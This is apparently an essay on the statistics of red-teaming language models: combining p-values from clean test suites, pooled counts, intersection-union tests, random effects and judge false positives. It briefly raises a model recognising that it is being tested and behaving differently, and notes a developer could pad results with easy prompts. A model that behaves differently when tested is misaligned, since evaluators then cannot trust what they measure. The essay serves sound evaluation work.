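Under the Poisson approximation, a clean suite with an expected count of λᵢ has a p-value of e^(−λᵢ). The sum of −ln p over all the suites is therefore λ, the total expected count.

If p is uniform, −ln p behaves like the waiting time until the next event in a process that produces one event per unit of time on average. Adding k such waiting times gives the time of the kth event. The kth event comes later than time λ exactly when no more than k − 1 events have happened by then. The number of events by time λ has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so for k clean suites,

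Fisher's p-value is the probability that a Poisson count with mean λ is at most k − 1, which equals e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

The pooled p-value is only the first term, e^(−λ). Each additional suite adds another term, even if the total number of prompts stays the same. The full sum is the p-value from a pooled analysis with k − 1 harmful events. Fisher's method therefore treats 3,000 clean prompts from five teams like 3,000 prompts that produced four harmful outputs.

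This deduction would be right if each team kept testing until its first harmful output and reported how many prompts that took. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (Contador and Wu, 2025) shows that for waiting times like these, Fisher's method is the most powerful way to test whether the rate is below a threshold. Five such teams would have seen five harmful outputs, four of them before the last. Fisher's formula makes the same deduction for five clean suites, even though they contain no harmful outputs.

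The table shows each method's p-value when the same 3,000 clean prompts are divided into equal suites, and the total expected count each method needs to reach a p-value of 0.05. The pooled count gives a p-value of 0.050 in every row and always needs an expected count of 3.00.

| Clean suites (k) | Fisher's p-value, 3,000 prompts in total | Stouffer's p-value, 3,000 prompts in total | λ needed with Fisher | λ needed with Stouffer |
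|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 4.74 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 6.30 | 5.30 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.608 | 9.15 | 7.33 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 15.71 | 11.99 |

At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, five teams using Fisher's method would need about 9,150 clean prompts in total (1,830 each), three times as many as the pooled count requires. With only their 3,000 prompts, the lowest harm rate they could reject would be about 1 in 330. With these methods, the conclusion depends on how an organisation divides its prompts into suites, which may only reflect how its teams are staffed.

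### How clean data can weaken the result

Suppose one team runs 3,000 prompts and finds no harmful behaviour, giving a p-value of 0.050. A second team then runs another 600 prompts on the same model and also finds none. The evidence of safety should be a little stronger, and the pooled p-value falls to 0.027. But Fisher's method gives 0.126 and unweighted Stouffer gives 0.14. Weighting Stouffer's method by the square root of the number of prompts lowers its p-value to 0.073, which is still higher than the first team's 0.050.

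With Fisher's method, the second team would need about 1,750 clean prompts just to bring the p-value back to 0.050. A developer planning to use the method would have a reason to leave out small clean suites, and an outside team that ran one would appear to have cast doubt on the model.

Adding more small suites doesn't fix this. Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2025), in *Federated epidemic surveillance*, cite a result that, as more equal p-values are combined, Fisher's combined p-value approaches 0 if each one is below 1/e (about 0.37) and 1 if each is above it. For Stouffer's method the dividing line is 0.5. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a clean suite needs about 1,000 prompts for a p-value below 1/e and 693 for one below 0.5, so suites of 600 are too small for either method.

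A hundred clean suites of 600 prompts each would contain 60,000 prompts. A model at the threshold rate would produce 60 harmful outputs on average, and its chance of producing none is less than 10^(−26). Yet Fisher's combined p-value would be above 0.999 and Stouffer's would be 0.89.

### Why p-values from counts are not uniform

The derivations of both methods assume a continuous measurement. A count of harmful events is discrete, so its p-value moves in jumps. At the threshold rate, a suite of 600 prompts produces no harmful events 55% of the time (p = 0.549), one event 33% of the time (p = 0.878) and two events 10% of the time (p = 0.977). Higher counts give p-values even closer to 1. The average p-value is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a uniform p-value.

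Both methods are still valid despite this. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance that it is at or below any level α is at most α. Discrete p-values meet this condition, and the chance is generally below α. Wang (2020), in *Testing with p\*-values*, points out that any formula that correctly combines uniform p-values, including Fisher's, is also valid for independent p-values that tend to be larger. The same is true of Stouffer's. An analyst who uses either method on independent suites will therefore wrongly declare a model at the threshold rate safe at most 5% of the time.

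With five suites of 600, this test avoids wrongly declaring models safe at the 5% level only because it cannot declare any model safe. Fisher's p-value is lowest when all five suites are clean, and even then it is 0.815. A model that never does harm would therefore fail, so the test has no power.

Standard software does not prevent this mistake. According to the documentation for *combine_pvalues*, a function in the Python library SciPy, its methods are intended only for tests based on continuous distributions, and Fisher's method will systematically overestimate the p-value when the tests are discrete. But the function receives only a list of p-values, so it cannot check what kind of test produced them, and it returns 0.815 for the five clean suites.

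According to SciPy's documentation, the problem also becomes less severe with large samples. For rare harms, the expected count matters more than the number of prompts, and 600 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% give an expected count of only 0.6. Stouffer's method has a similar limitation when the Z-values come from a normal approximation to counts. According to Cousins, William Cochran endorsed adding such values when the proportions all lay between 20% and 80%. A harm rate of 0.1% is far outside that range.

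### Mid-p-values and other repairs

Statisticians have tried several ways to recover the lost power. The best known is the mid-p-value, which adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. No result is more extreme than a clean suite, so its mid-p-value is half of 0.549, or 0.274. Under the null hypothesis, mid-p-values average exactly 0.5, as uniform p-values do.

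Using Fisher's formula on five mid-p-values of 0.274 gives about 0.23, which is much closer to 0.050 than 0.815 is. However, Wang explains that mid-p-values are not valid p-values, and that Fisher's formula does not generally control the error rate when applied to them. For example, a single suite has a mid-p-value of 0.05 after about 2,300 clean prompts, but a model at the threshold rate would pass that suite 10% of the time. Doubling a mid-p-value always gives a valid p-value, but for each of these clean suites that just restores the original 0.549.

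Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, found ways to combine independent mid-p-values without giving up the guarantee. They proved upper bounds on how often a given combination could occur if every null hypothesis were true, and an analyst can use such a bound as the combined p-value. If F is Fisher's sum for k mid-p-values, and F is at least 2k, their simplest bound for it is

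exp(k − F/2 − k × ln(2k/F)).

For the five clean suites, F is 12.9 and the bound is about 0.83, slightly worse than Fisher's method gives on ordinary p-values. They also give two other bounds for the same sum, and the better one is about 0.70 here.

Their bound for the average of the mid-p-values works better on this example. If the average is below 0.5 by an amount t, the bound is exp(−6kt²). Here t is 0.226, so the bound is about 0.22. Fisher's formula on mid-p-values gives about the same value, but without a guarantee. Bringing the bound below 0.05 would still take ten clean suites of 600, twice as many as with the pooled count. The guarantee also depends heavily on independence. In Wang's simulations, a test based on this bound had a false-positive rate of up to about 40% when the results were mildly correlated.

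Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues developed these bounds for a problem in computer security, where they found mid-p-values very useful. Their data covered 58 days of connections among about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. During that period, a red team attacked the network from four of the computers. For each computer, they tested whether it had made new connections to machines that seldom received any. Many pairs of computers never connected, which made the p-values partly discrete.

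The busiest of the four attacking computers had 534 connections, of which 296 belonged to the attack. Fisher's method on ordinary p-values ranked it joint 8,118th for suspicious behaviour. With mid-p-values and the new bound, it ranked second. The other three attacking computers ranked 384th, 550th and 1,079th.

For a safety claim, though, the combined p-value matters more than the rank, and here the bound did not help. The busiest computer's combined p-value was close to 1 with both methods. The bound for the average gave about 10^(−7) for the same computer and ranked it eighth. A security team can use a ranking to decide which machine to inspect first, but a developer with one model and a threshold rate has nothing to rank, so a better ranking alone would not support the claim.

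Another repair replaces each discrete p-value with a random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.549 for a clean suite. These randomised p-values are exactly uniform at the threshold rate, so Fisher's method gives valid combined p-values. But with the five clean suites, about 27% of draws would give a combined p-value below 0.05, so two analysts with identical data could reach opposite conclusions. A developer could also keep drawing until the result was favourable.

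Contador and Wu replace the random draw with an average. For a clean suite, they average −2 ln p over all values of p between 0 and 0.549, which gives 3.2 instead of 1.2. They then compare the sum with a distribution that has the correct mean and variance for the discrete data. This gives a p-value of about 0.036 for the five clean suites. The exact probability is 0.050, so the adjustment overcorrects and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

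The adjustment becomes accurate only as the number of tests grows, and here there are only five. Contador and Wu also propose choosing among methods by how much of the continuous statistic's variance remains in the discrete data. When most of the probability is on the smallest p-value, as it is here, they recommend a variant of Fisher's method that uses 1 − p in place of p and treats a small sum as evidence. Karl Pearson proposed this variant in 1933. On the running example, their adjusted version gives about 0.024, which is even further from the exact answer.

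Their method does well with more tests. In one simulation, they combined 100 tests of five trials each, with a threshold rate of 10%. The expected count per test was 0.5, close to the 0.6 of each suite in the running example. The recommended method had almost the same power as the best possible test. But that test was the pooled count, which adds up the events across all 500 trials and calculates one binomial p-value. Anyone who has the counts can calculate that p-value exactly, without an adjustment.

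### What the total count keeps

If every trial has the same harm rate θ, the total count of harmful events contains all the information the suites provide about θ. Suppose the suites produce X harmful events in N independent trials. Any particular sequence of harmful and harmless outputs has probability θ^X × (1 − θ)^(N−X), regardless of where one suite ends and the next begins. Given X and N, every way of distributing the harmful events among the trials is therefore equally likely, whatever θ is. The distribution might suggest that the suites have different harm rates, but it adds no information about a shared rate.

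Fisher's method does respond to how harmful outputs are distributed across suites, sometimes strangely. If two of the five suites produce one harmful output each and the others are clean, Fisher's p-value is 0.94. If one suite produces 50 and the other four are clean, it is 0.90, which is slightly better evidence of safety. This happens because the bad suite's p-value cannot exceed 1, so the method barely distinguishes a few harmful outputs from many. The pooled count gives a p-value of 0.42 for two harmful outputs and one indistinguishable from 1 for 50.

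Combining p-values makes more sense when the counts are unavailable. Lyu and colleagues studied how to detect a surge in disease when hospitals are unwilling to share patient numbers, partly because the numbers might reveal their market share. Each hospital would test its own data for a surge and report only the p-value. They found that fairly simple ways of combining the p-values came close to an analysis of the full data. They also recommend using estimates of each site's share and of the total count where possible, since these recover some of the lost information.

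Red teams have less to gain from this kind of secrecy. They may have good reasons to keep their prompts private, but the pooled count requires only two numbers from each suite. Withholding the number of trials would not keep it secret, because if a team reports a clean suite with a p-value of 0.549 for a threshold of 1 in 1,000, anyone can work out that it ran 600 trials.

Cousins concludes that the question of how to combine two p-values is ill-posed, because the best answer depends on information that the p-values don't contain. The reviews he lists disagree about Stouffer's method, which is also called the inverse normal procedure. In 1978, one recommended it as the most serviceable method across the widest range of conditions, while another found it "difficult to recommend the inverse normal procedure in any circumstance". Twenty years earlier, the mathematician Tamás Lipták had shown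 that in a broad family of formulas that includes both Fisher's and Stouffer's, each choice of formula and weights is the best one for some testing problem, so no method is best for all of them.

He advises using the original data when they are available, and gives an example in which a little extra information is enough. Two students each test whether an electrical resistor obeys a given formula, and each reports a p-value from a chi-square test. If they also report how many measurements they made, a reader can recover both chi-square values, add them and get the same answer as from the pooled data. For red-team suites with a common harm rate and threshold, it is enough to know that every suite was clean. The analyst can then multiply the five p-values of 0.549 to get 0.050, which is the combined p-value and needs no further calculation.

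## Which harm rate a combined result is about

Multiplying the five p-values of 0.549 to get 0.050 is correct if the five suites share one harm rate, but real suites often differ. One team might ask for dangerous chemistry in English, another might translate its requests into less common languages, and a third might hide instructions in files that a coding agent reads. The same model can have a different harm rate on each suite, so a combined p-value means little unless it is clear which of these rates it refers to.

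### Two suites with opposite results

Suppose team A runs 9,000 prompts and records no harmful events, while team B runs 600 and records three. A model at the threshold rate of 1 in 1,000 would average nine events over A's prompts, so A's p-value is about 0.0001. B's observed rate is 1 in 200, five times the threshold. Its p-value is 0.997, the probability of three or fewer events when 0.6 are expected. B's result is evidence of danger, because a model at the threshold would produce three or more events in 600 prompts only 2.3% of the time.

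Fisher's method combines the two p-values into 0.001, which looks like strong evidence of safety, but the result would still be 0.001 if all 600 of B's prompts had produced harm.

Stouffer's method does better here with equal weights. It converts B's p-value to a Z-value of −2.7, which cancels most of A's 3.7, and the combined p-value is 0.25. But if the analyst weights each suite by the square root of its size, as is common, the p-value falls to 0.002. Even with equal weights, it would fall to 0.012 if A had run 20,000 clean prompts.

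The pooled count also hides B's result, because it leaves out which suite the events came from. It has three events in 9,600 prompts, compared with 9.6 expected at the threshold, which gives a p-value of 0.014. All three events came from B. If both suites had the same harm rate, each event would have a 1 in 16 chance of coming from B, and the chance of all three coming from B would be 1 in 4,096. The two suites almost certainly have different rates.

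### Three null hypotheses

With reversed nulls, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods test the global null that every suite has a harm rate of θ0 or more. Rejecting it shows that at least one suite has a rate below θ0. In the example, that suite is A, so the rejection is probably correct, but it doesn't support the safety claim.

When testers are looking for danger, rejecting the global null is enough for a warning, because real misbehaviour in even one suite matters. Claiming that the model is safe on every suite requires rejecting a different null hypothesis, that at least one suite has a harm rate of θ0 or more. This is a union null, because it is true if any individual null is true.

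| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows | p-value for suites A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both suites have rates of θ0 or more (global null) | At least one rate is below θ0 | 0.001 (Fisher) |
| The average rate is θ0 or more | The average is below θ0 | 0.014 (pooled count) |
| At least one suite has a rate of θ0 or more (union null) | Both rates are below θ0 | 0.997 (largest p-value) |

The test in the last row comes from quality control. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) asks how a buyer should decide whether a product meets several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test,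 and it amounts to using the largest p-value as the combined one.

Running several tests at the 5% level doesn't require a correction for multiple testing here, because the buyer accepts only if all of them pass. Suppose one suite has a harm rate of θ0 or more. The developer can wrongly declare every suite safe only if that suite passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds however the suites are related, provided the prompts within each suite are independent. A developer who wanted to claim safety only for the suites that passed would need a correction, because with five independent tests at the 5% level and every suite at the threshold, at least one would pass 23% of the time.

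### The cost of passing every suite

With zero events, a suite needs 2,995 prompts to pass alone at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Five suites therefore need 14,975, about five times as many as the pooled count requires. A safe model is also more likely to fail. If its harm rate were 1 in 10,000 on every suite, it would produce no harmful events in 14,975 prompts 22% of the time, compared with 74% for the original 3,000. Allowing one event per suite would raise the pass rate to about 65%, but each suite would then need about 4,740 prompts.

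Berger shows that the hardest case to catch is a product that just fails one standard and is very good on all the others. For red-teaming, that would be a model that never does harm on four suites and sits exactly at the threshold on the fifth. Its chance of passing is the full 5%. The test is much stricter on a model that is at the threshold on all five suites, which would pass less than once in three million attempts.

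A more sophisticated test would not help much. Under certain conditions, Berger's test is the most powerful test in which a better result on one standard never counts against the product. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, point out that dropping this property always allows a more powerful test, but that such tests are usually too unreasonable to use. A developer would struggle to defend a test that a model could fail because one of its results had improved.

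### At least u of k suites

A less demanding claim is that most of the suites have low rates. In 2008 Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published a general test for such claims. Their partial conjunction null is the hypothesis that fewer than u of the k individual nulls are false, so rejecting it shows that at least u are false. The analyst ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest with a method such as Fisher's. With u = 1 this is the ordinary test of the global null, and with u = k only the largest p-value remains, as in Berger's test.

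The same method works with the pooled count. If every suite is clean, the smallest p-values come from the largest suites, so the analyst sets aside the u − 1 largest suites and pools the rest. The table applies this to the running example.

| Claim about the five suites | p-value with 600 clean prompts each | Total clean prompts needed, in equal suites |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 0.050 | 2,995 |
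| At least two are | 0.091 | 3,745 |
| At least three are | 0.17 | 4,995 |
| At least four are | 0.30 | 7,490 |
| All five are | 0.55 | 14,975 |

Heller (2012), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, explains that an analyst can test u = 1, 2 and so on in order, stop at the first non-rejection, and get a lower confidence limit on the number of false nulls. For the five clean suites, that limit is one. With 95% confidence, at least one suite has a harm rate below the threshold, but the test does not identify which. If all five suites share one rate, one low rate means that all are low, so the 0.050 supports the full safety claim. Without that assumption, it supports only the claim that at least one suite's rate is below the threshold.

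AI researchers have faced this problem when comparing language-processing algorithms on several datasets. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) warns that rejecting the global null shows only that one algorithm beats another on at least one dataset, and it recommends the partial conjunction test as a compromise. For a safety claim, though, showing that the harm rate is low on at least four of five suites is awkward, because someone would have to explain why a high rate on the remaining suite would be acceptable without knowing which suite it is.

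### The dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had a similar argument in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2005. Researchers often want to find brain areas that are active during both of two tasks. A popular software package, SPM, took the weaker of the two results at each point in the brain and compared it with what would be expected if neither task had any effect. In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) pointed out that a significant result therefore meant only that at least one task activated the area. They surveyed recent studies and found that researchers very often took it to mean that both did. They proposed comparing the larger of the two p-values with the usual threshold instead, and released modified software that did this.

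The original rule is much more lenient. For k independent tests, it requires the largest p-value to be below the kth root of 0.05. *Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics*, a study of brain connections in patients at three psychiatric centres, gives this limit as 0.368 for three tests, although it reported results only at much stricter levels. For five tests the limit is 0.549. The five clean suites just meet it, so the rule gives the same p-value as pooling them, 0.050.

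Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), who developed the original method, agreed in their reply, *Conjunction revisited*, that the old test did not control false positives for claims that every effect was real. But they called the corrected test very conservative and argued that researchers generally don't need to show that every effect is real. When several comparisons test the same treatment, they thought it enough to show that at least one effect is real. For other comparisons, they changed SPM so that it could test whether more than a chosen number of effects were real.

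Their argument is reasonable for researchers who want to show that a treatment has an effect. It is weaker for a safety claim, because a low harm rate on one suite does not make up for a high rate on another. A developer could use the argument only after showing that the suites measure the same harm rate.

### What the pooled count estimates

When the suites have different harm rates, the pooled count is still meaningful, but it describes their average rate. Under the Poisson approximation, the total number of events depends only on the sum of the suites' expected counts, so the pooled upper limit is a valid limit on the average harm rate, with each suite weighted by its number of prompts. For the five clean suites, the average is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but the limit for any one suite is still 1 in 200. If four suites had a rate of zero and the fifth had a rate of 1 in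 250, the average would be below the threshold.

The testers choose these weights when they decide how many prompts to run. In the two-suite example, A supplies 94% of the prompts and B 6%. If real use has the same proportions, the observed average of 1 in 3,200 is a sensible estimate. The estimate exceeds the threshold if more than 20% of real use is like B's suite. If half is, the estimate is 1 in 400, well above the threshold. A developer unhappy with B's three harmful events could bring the pooled p-value below 0.05 by adding about 7,150 easier prompts that produce no harmful events.

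Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, avoids this problem by separating two distributions. The target distribution is how common each kind of input is in the population the claim is about, and the sampling distribution is how common it is in the test. Hait compares two systems, but the distinction applies equally well to a single model's harm rate.

For clean suites, the adjustment is simple. Let nᵢ be the number of prompts in suite i and qᵢ the share of real use that it represents. A clean result excludes, at 95% confidence, any set of harm rates that would produce more than about three expected events in total. The worst case that remains puts all the harm in the suite with the fewest test prompts for its share of real use. So the upper limit on the harm rate in real use is about

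3 × the largest value of qᵢ/nᵢ.

If each of the five suites represents 20% of real use, the limit is still 1 in 1,000. If one represents 60% and the others 10% each, the limit rises to 1 in 333. The pooled limit of 3/N is correct only when the suite sizes match the shares of real use.

Developers may not know those shares before release. Suppose a product's traffic could be either 90% coding and 10% chat, or half of each. Hait treats a claim about several possible mixtures as another intersection-union problem, so the analyst can test each mixture at the full 5% level and require all of them to pass. But no single set of test prompts can match both mixtures. One of Hait's results implies that the best compromise is nine coding prompts for every five chat prompts, which raises the limit by a factor of 1.4. With 3,000 clean prompts, the limit would be about 1 in 710 for either mixture.

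### From test prompts to real use

The formula has no finite answer if some kind of request appears in real use but not in any suite, because nᵢ is then zero. Kaur gives a more general version of this argument. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of prompts in real use. Suppose the model does harm on every prompt in some region and on none outside it. The region can have an arbitrarily small probability under Q and still have a probability close to 1 under P.

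For example, the region might contain 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 99% of real requests. A test of 3,000 prompts would be clean 97% of the time, yet nearly every answer in real use would be harmful. This case is extreme, but a clean result doesn't rule it out. Kaur concludes that without a linking assumption about how two distributions are related, a clean test on one puts no upper limit on the harm rate under the other.

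One way to link the test results to real use is to assume that no kind of request is more than c times as common in real use as in the tests, and that the model treats the same request alike in both settings. The harm rate in real use is then at most c times the rate in the tests. If c is 10, the five clean suites give an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the rate in real use. The second assumption may be false if the model recognises a test.

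A particular value of c is hard to justify for red-team suites. Kaur describes real use as a mixture of ordinary requests, attempts at misuse, deliberate attacks, and multilingual, encoded and role-play versions of all these. Testers can estimate the share of ordinary requests from usage records, but attacks change as attackers learn what works. Kaur also found that two popular suites bear little resemblance to ordinary queries, which suggests that any link between the suites and real use needs to be justified. Replaying real traffic, as OpenAI did with its own staff's coding tasks, comes closest to making c equal to 1, but only for the kind of traffic replayed.

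### Medical trials with no events

Medical researchers have been combining studies of rare harms for much longer, and their best-known dispute is about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher in patients who took it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.03 to 1.98, so the result was only just significant. They had left out trials in which nobody in either group had a heart attack.

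Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 54 eligible trials. Sixteen of them, with 4,241 patients, recorded no heart attacks, and 31 recorded no cardiovascular deaths. When they included all 54 and measured the difference in risk instead of the odds ratio, the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant (p = 0.06). When they kept only trials in which both groups took the same other medicines, the evidence of harm became stronger, and the increase in cardiovascular deaths became significant too. They considered both choices reasonable.

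The usual reason for excluding trials with no events is that they contain no information about relative risk. Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues (2025) give the mathematical argument in *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data*. Given the total number of events in a trial, the evidence about relative risk lies in how those events divide between the two groups, so a trial with no events provides none. Not everyone accepts this as a reason for exclusion, and *Assessment of inverse publication bias in safety outcomes* describes the debate as ongoing.

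This argument for exclusion does not apply to red-teaming, because a safety claim compares one model's absolute harm rate with a fixed threshold, and a clean suite does provide evidence about an absolute rate. Excluding clean suites would make the model look worse than it is, and if all five suites were clean, no data would be left.

Continuity corrections do not carry over either. They add a fraction of an event, usually a half, to avoid dividing by zero. In the analysis by Gronsbell and colleagues, such a correction reduced the estimated odds ratio for heart attacks from 1.42 to 1.23, which was no longer statistically significant. In the running example, adding half an event to each clean suite of 600 would give an estimated harm rate of about 1 in 1,200. If one team had run the same 3,000 prompts as a single suite, the estimate would be about 1 in 6,000. Exact upper limits can be calculated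 from zero counts without a correction.

It is more useful to repeat the analysis without each study in turn, as *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Noncardiometabolic Outcomes* did in reviewing trials of a newer class of diabetes drugs. For rosiglitazone, Gronsbell and colleagues report that removing the two largest trials made the result for heart attacks non-significant and the one for cardiovascular deaths significant. In the two-suite example, the p-value is 0.0001 without B and 0.997 without A, so the pooled 0.014 depends on A.

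Medical statisticians also distinguish fixed-effect methods, which assume every trial has the same true effect, from random-effects methods, which treat the trials as a sample from a wider population with varying effects. In simulations with rare events and widely varying effects, Gronsbell and colleagues found that five standard methods all produced too many false positives. For four of the five, adding trials made the problem worse.

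The random-effects idea also applies to red-team suites, where it can make clean results much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer's claim covers every suite that a competent team might write, and the five actual suites are a random sample of these. Suppose the model never does harm on 80% of possible suites and has a harm rate of 1 in 100 on the rest. The average rate is then 1 in 500, twice the threshold. If every suite had that average rate, five suites of 600 prompts would all be clean only 0.25% of the time. Because the rate varies between suites, they would all be clean 33% of the time, and longer suites would hardly change this. The probability that all suites are clean would fall below 5% only with 14 or more suites.

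Five clean suites also don't show how much the rates vary, because zero events in every suite could result from uniformly low rates or from a sample that happened to miss the dangerous 20%. Gronsbell and colleagues' exact method cannot help, since it too discards trials without events. Some medical models, such as *ZIBGLMM*, allow for a subpopulation with extremely low risk, but they need events elsewhere in the data to estimate its size. With only clean suites, any figure for the variation has to come from outside the tests.

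### When the average is the right target

There is a good case for pooling when the claim concerns one well-defined population of requests and every suite is a random sample from it. The suites then have the same expected harm rate, even if some kinds of request are much more dangerous than others. This average rate determines how many harmful answers users will receive, and dividing the prompts among five teams shares the work without changing the rate.

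In that situation, requiring every suite to pass would waste most of the testing budget. Hait recommends pooling by default when the researchers specified a single target distribution in advance. In his simplified model with equal groups, a guarantee for each group multiplies the testing required by at least the number of groups, which matches the fivefold increase in the running example. He considers the extra guarantees worthwhile when people need results for each group or may want to change the weights later.

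Even the two-suite result could be acceptable on this basis. If 6% of real requests resemble B's prompts, the observed rates imply about 310 harmful answers per million requests, well below the 1,000 the threshold allows. But that share has to stay near 6%. An attacker who discovers that requests like B's work can send only those, and will then get a harmful answer about once in 200 attempts.

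## Poisson counting significance and upper limits

Many physics experiments also pool counts of rare events. A particle physicist counts the collisions that might have produced a new particle, and a gamma-ray astronomer counts the photons arriving from the direction of a possible source. Both counts include background events that come from other causes. Counting significance measures how far the total exceeds this background, in standard deviations.

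In red-teaming, the background is the judge's false alarms, which the calculations for the five suites have so far left out. Physicists' methods allow for a background, but their significance formulas test only for an excess over it. When physicists find nothing, they report an upper limit instead.

### Measuring an excess

Suppose an experiment records n events when b background events are expected. The excess, s, is n − b. A Poisson count with mean b has a standard deviation of √b, so the simplest measure of significance is s/√b. This measure treats the count as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when b is small.

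The exact Poisson significance avoids this approximation. It is the p-value, the probability that background alone would produce n or more events, converted into standard deviations as in Stouffer's method. Three standard deviations correspond to a p-value of 0.00135, and five to about 1 in 3.5 million.

Bityukov, Krasnikov and Nikitenko, in *On the Combining Significances*, use another formula, which they call S_c12:

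S_c12 = 2 × (√n − √b).

For a planned experiment, s + b replaces n. The formula works because the square root of a large Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the count's mean, so doubling it gives a standard deviation of about 1. In the paper's simulations with 70 events expected in total, S_c12 was close to normally distributed. The formula is less accurate for rare events. If b = 1 and there is no signal, S_c12 has a mean of −0.45 and a standard deviation of 1.27, instead of 0 and 1.

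All three formulas treat b as known, but experimenters usually have to estimate it. Astronomers do this by pointing the telescope at the possible source ("on") and then at an empty patch of sky nearby ("off"). Let τ be the ratio of off-source to on-source observing time. If the source emits nothing, each recorded photon has probability 1/(1 + τ) of being in the on-source sample. The on/off test, which doesn't require a value for b, takes as its p-value the binomial probability that at least as many of the photons would fall in that sample as did.

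### Four flags from a judge

In red-teaming, the "on" sample would be the target model's responses. The "off" sample would come from a reference model that the team is confident lacks the behaviour, so any flags on its responses are false positives. Suppose the judge flags 4 of 3,000 responses from the target and 5 of 15,000 from the reference. The "off" sample is five times as large, so the estimated background in the "on" sample is b = 5/5 = 1.

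Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, include these same counts as an artificial test case. The methods give very different answers:

| Method | Standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| s/√b | 3.00 | 0.001 |
| Exact Poisson, treating b = 1 as known | 2.08 | 0.019 |
| S_c12 | 2.00 | 0.023 |
| On/off binomial test | 1.66 | 0.048 |

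In the on/off calculation, each of the nine flags has a one in six chance of being on a target response if the target is harmless. The probability that four or more flags are on target responses is then 0.048. The Poisson p-value is smaller because it treats the background as exactly 1, and five control flags are too few to establish that value. Bityukov, in *On the Signal Significance in the Presence of Systematic and Statistical Uncertainties*, deals with a similar problem by using the largest background he considers possible. With a background of 1.37 instead of 1, the Poisson p-value would reach 0.05.

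The choice of method affects how often a harmless model would set off a false alarm. Suppose the true background is 1 and the team raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. The false-alarm rate is then about 12% with s/√b, about 5% with the Poisson test using the estimated background, and about 2% with the on/off test. The Poisson test lands near the intended 5% partly by luck. Small counts change in whole steps, which makes the test stricter, and this roughly cancels the error from treating b as known.

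Cousins and colleagues calculated error rates like these over a wide range of backgrounds and control samples. By construction, the on/off test never exceeded its stated error rate, but it could be very conservative when counts were low. A likelihood-ratio formula popular in gamma-ray astronomy was usually accurate and overstated significance by at most about half a standard deviation. The most common method in particle physics, which averages the Poisson p-value over a normal distribution for the background, overstated significance by up to two standard deviations when the control sample was very small.

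The simpler formulas are even less accurate when the control sample is small. Another of their artificial cases has 200 events in the signal sample and 10 in a control sample one-tenth its size. The estimated background is 100, so s/√b gives 10 standard deviations, but the on/off test gives only 2.2. A red team should therefore run at least as many prompts on the reference model as on the target, and preferably several times as many.

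### Whether a reference model measures the right background

One false flag in 3,000 is an optimistic rate for current judges. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 992 responses that the human annotator considered harmless, and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 45. At those rates, 3,000 harmless responses would produce about 18 false flags with the HarmBench classifier and 136 with OpenAI's. A model at the threshold rate of 1 in 1,000 would add only three true flags, an excess of 0.7 standard deviations with the HarmBench classifier and less with OpenAI's.

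The on/off test also assumes that the judge has the same false-positive rate on both models. This was not true of OpenAI's classifier, which wrongly flagged 11 responses from Llama 2 and 34 from Llama 3 on the same prompts. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the classifier apparently flagged them because they mentioned the topic. If a team had used Llama 2 as the reference for Llama 3, these false flags alone would have produced an excess of 3.3 standard deviations.

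A red team can read the four flagged responses and judge whether each is harmful, which is an advantage over physicists, who often cannot tell whether an individual event is signal or background. Human review of every flag removes most of the background, but the result then depends on the reviewers' judgement. Subtracting an estimated background makes more sense when there are too many flags to read, or when reviewers cannot agree on what counts as harmful.

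### The five-standard-deviation convention

Particle physicists usually require an excess of five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the argument for this threshold to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. Physicists then looked for new particles by searching histograms for bumps, and Rosenfeld estimated that they were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone produces an excess of four standard deviations about once in 32,000 tries, so several would turn up every year. An excess of five standard deviations would turn up by chance about once in 35 years.

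Red teams that scan many behaviours face what physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. If a team tests a harmless model for 20 behaviours and reports only the largest excess, it could find a p-value of 0.048 or lower up to 63% of the time, so four flags against a background of 1 would be unremarkable.

### Why significance cannot express absence

If the judge makes no mistakes and the five suites are clean, n and b are both zero. S_c12 is then zero, s/√b is zero divided by zero, and the exact Poisson p-value is 1, as in any clean test of a zero harm rate. The number of prompts enters these formulas only through the background, so when the background is zero, 10 prompts and 10 million give the same result.

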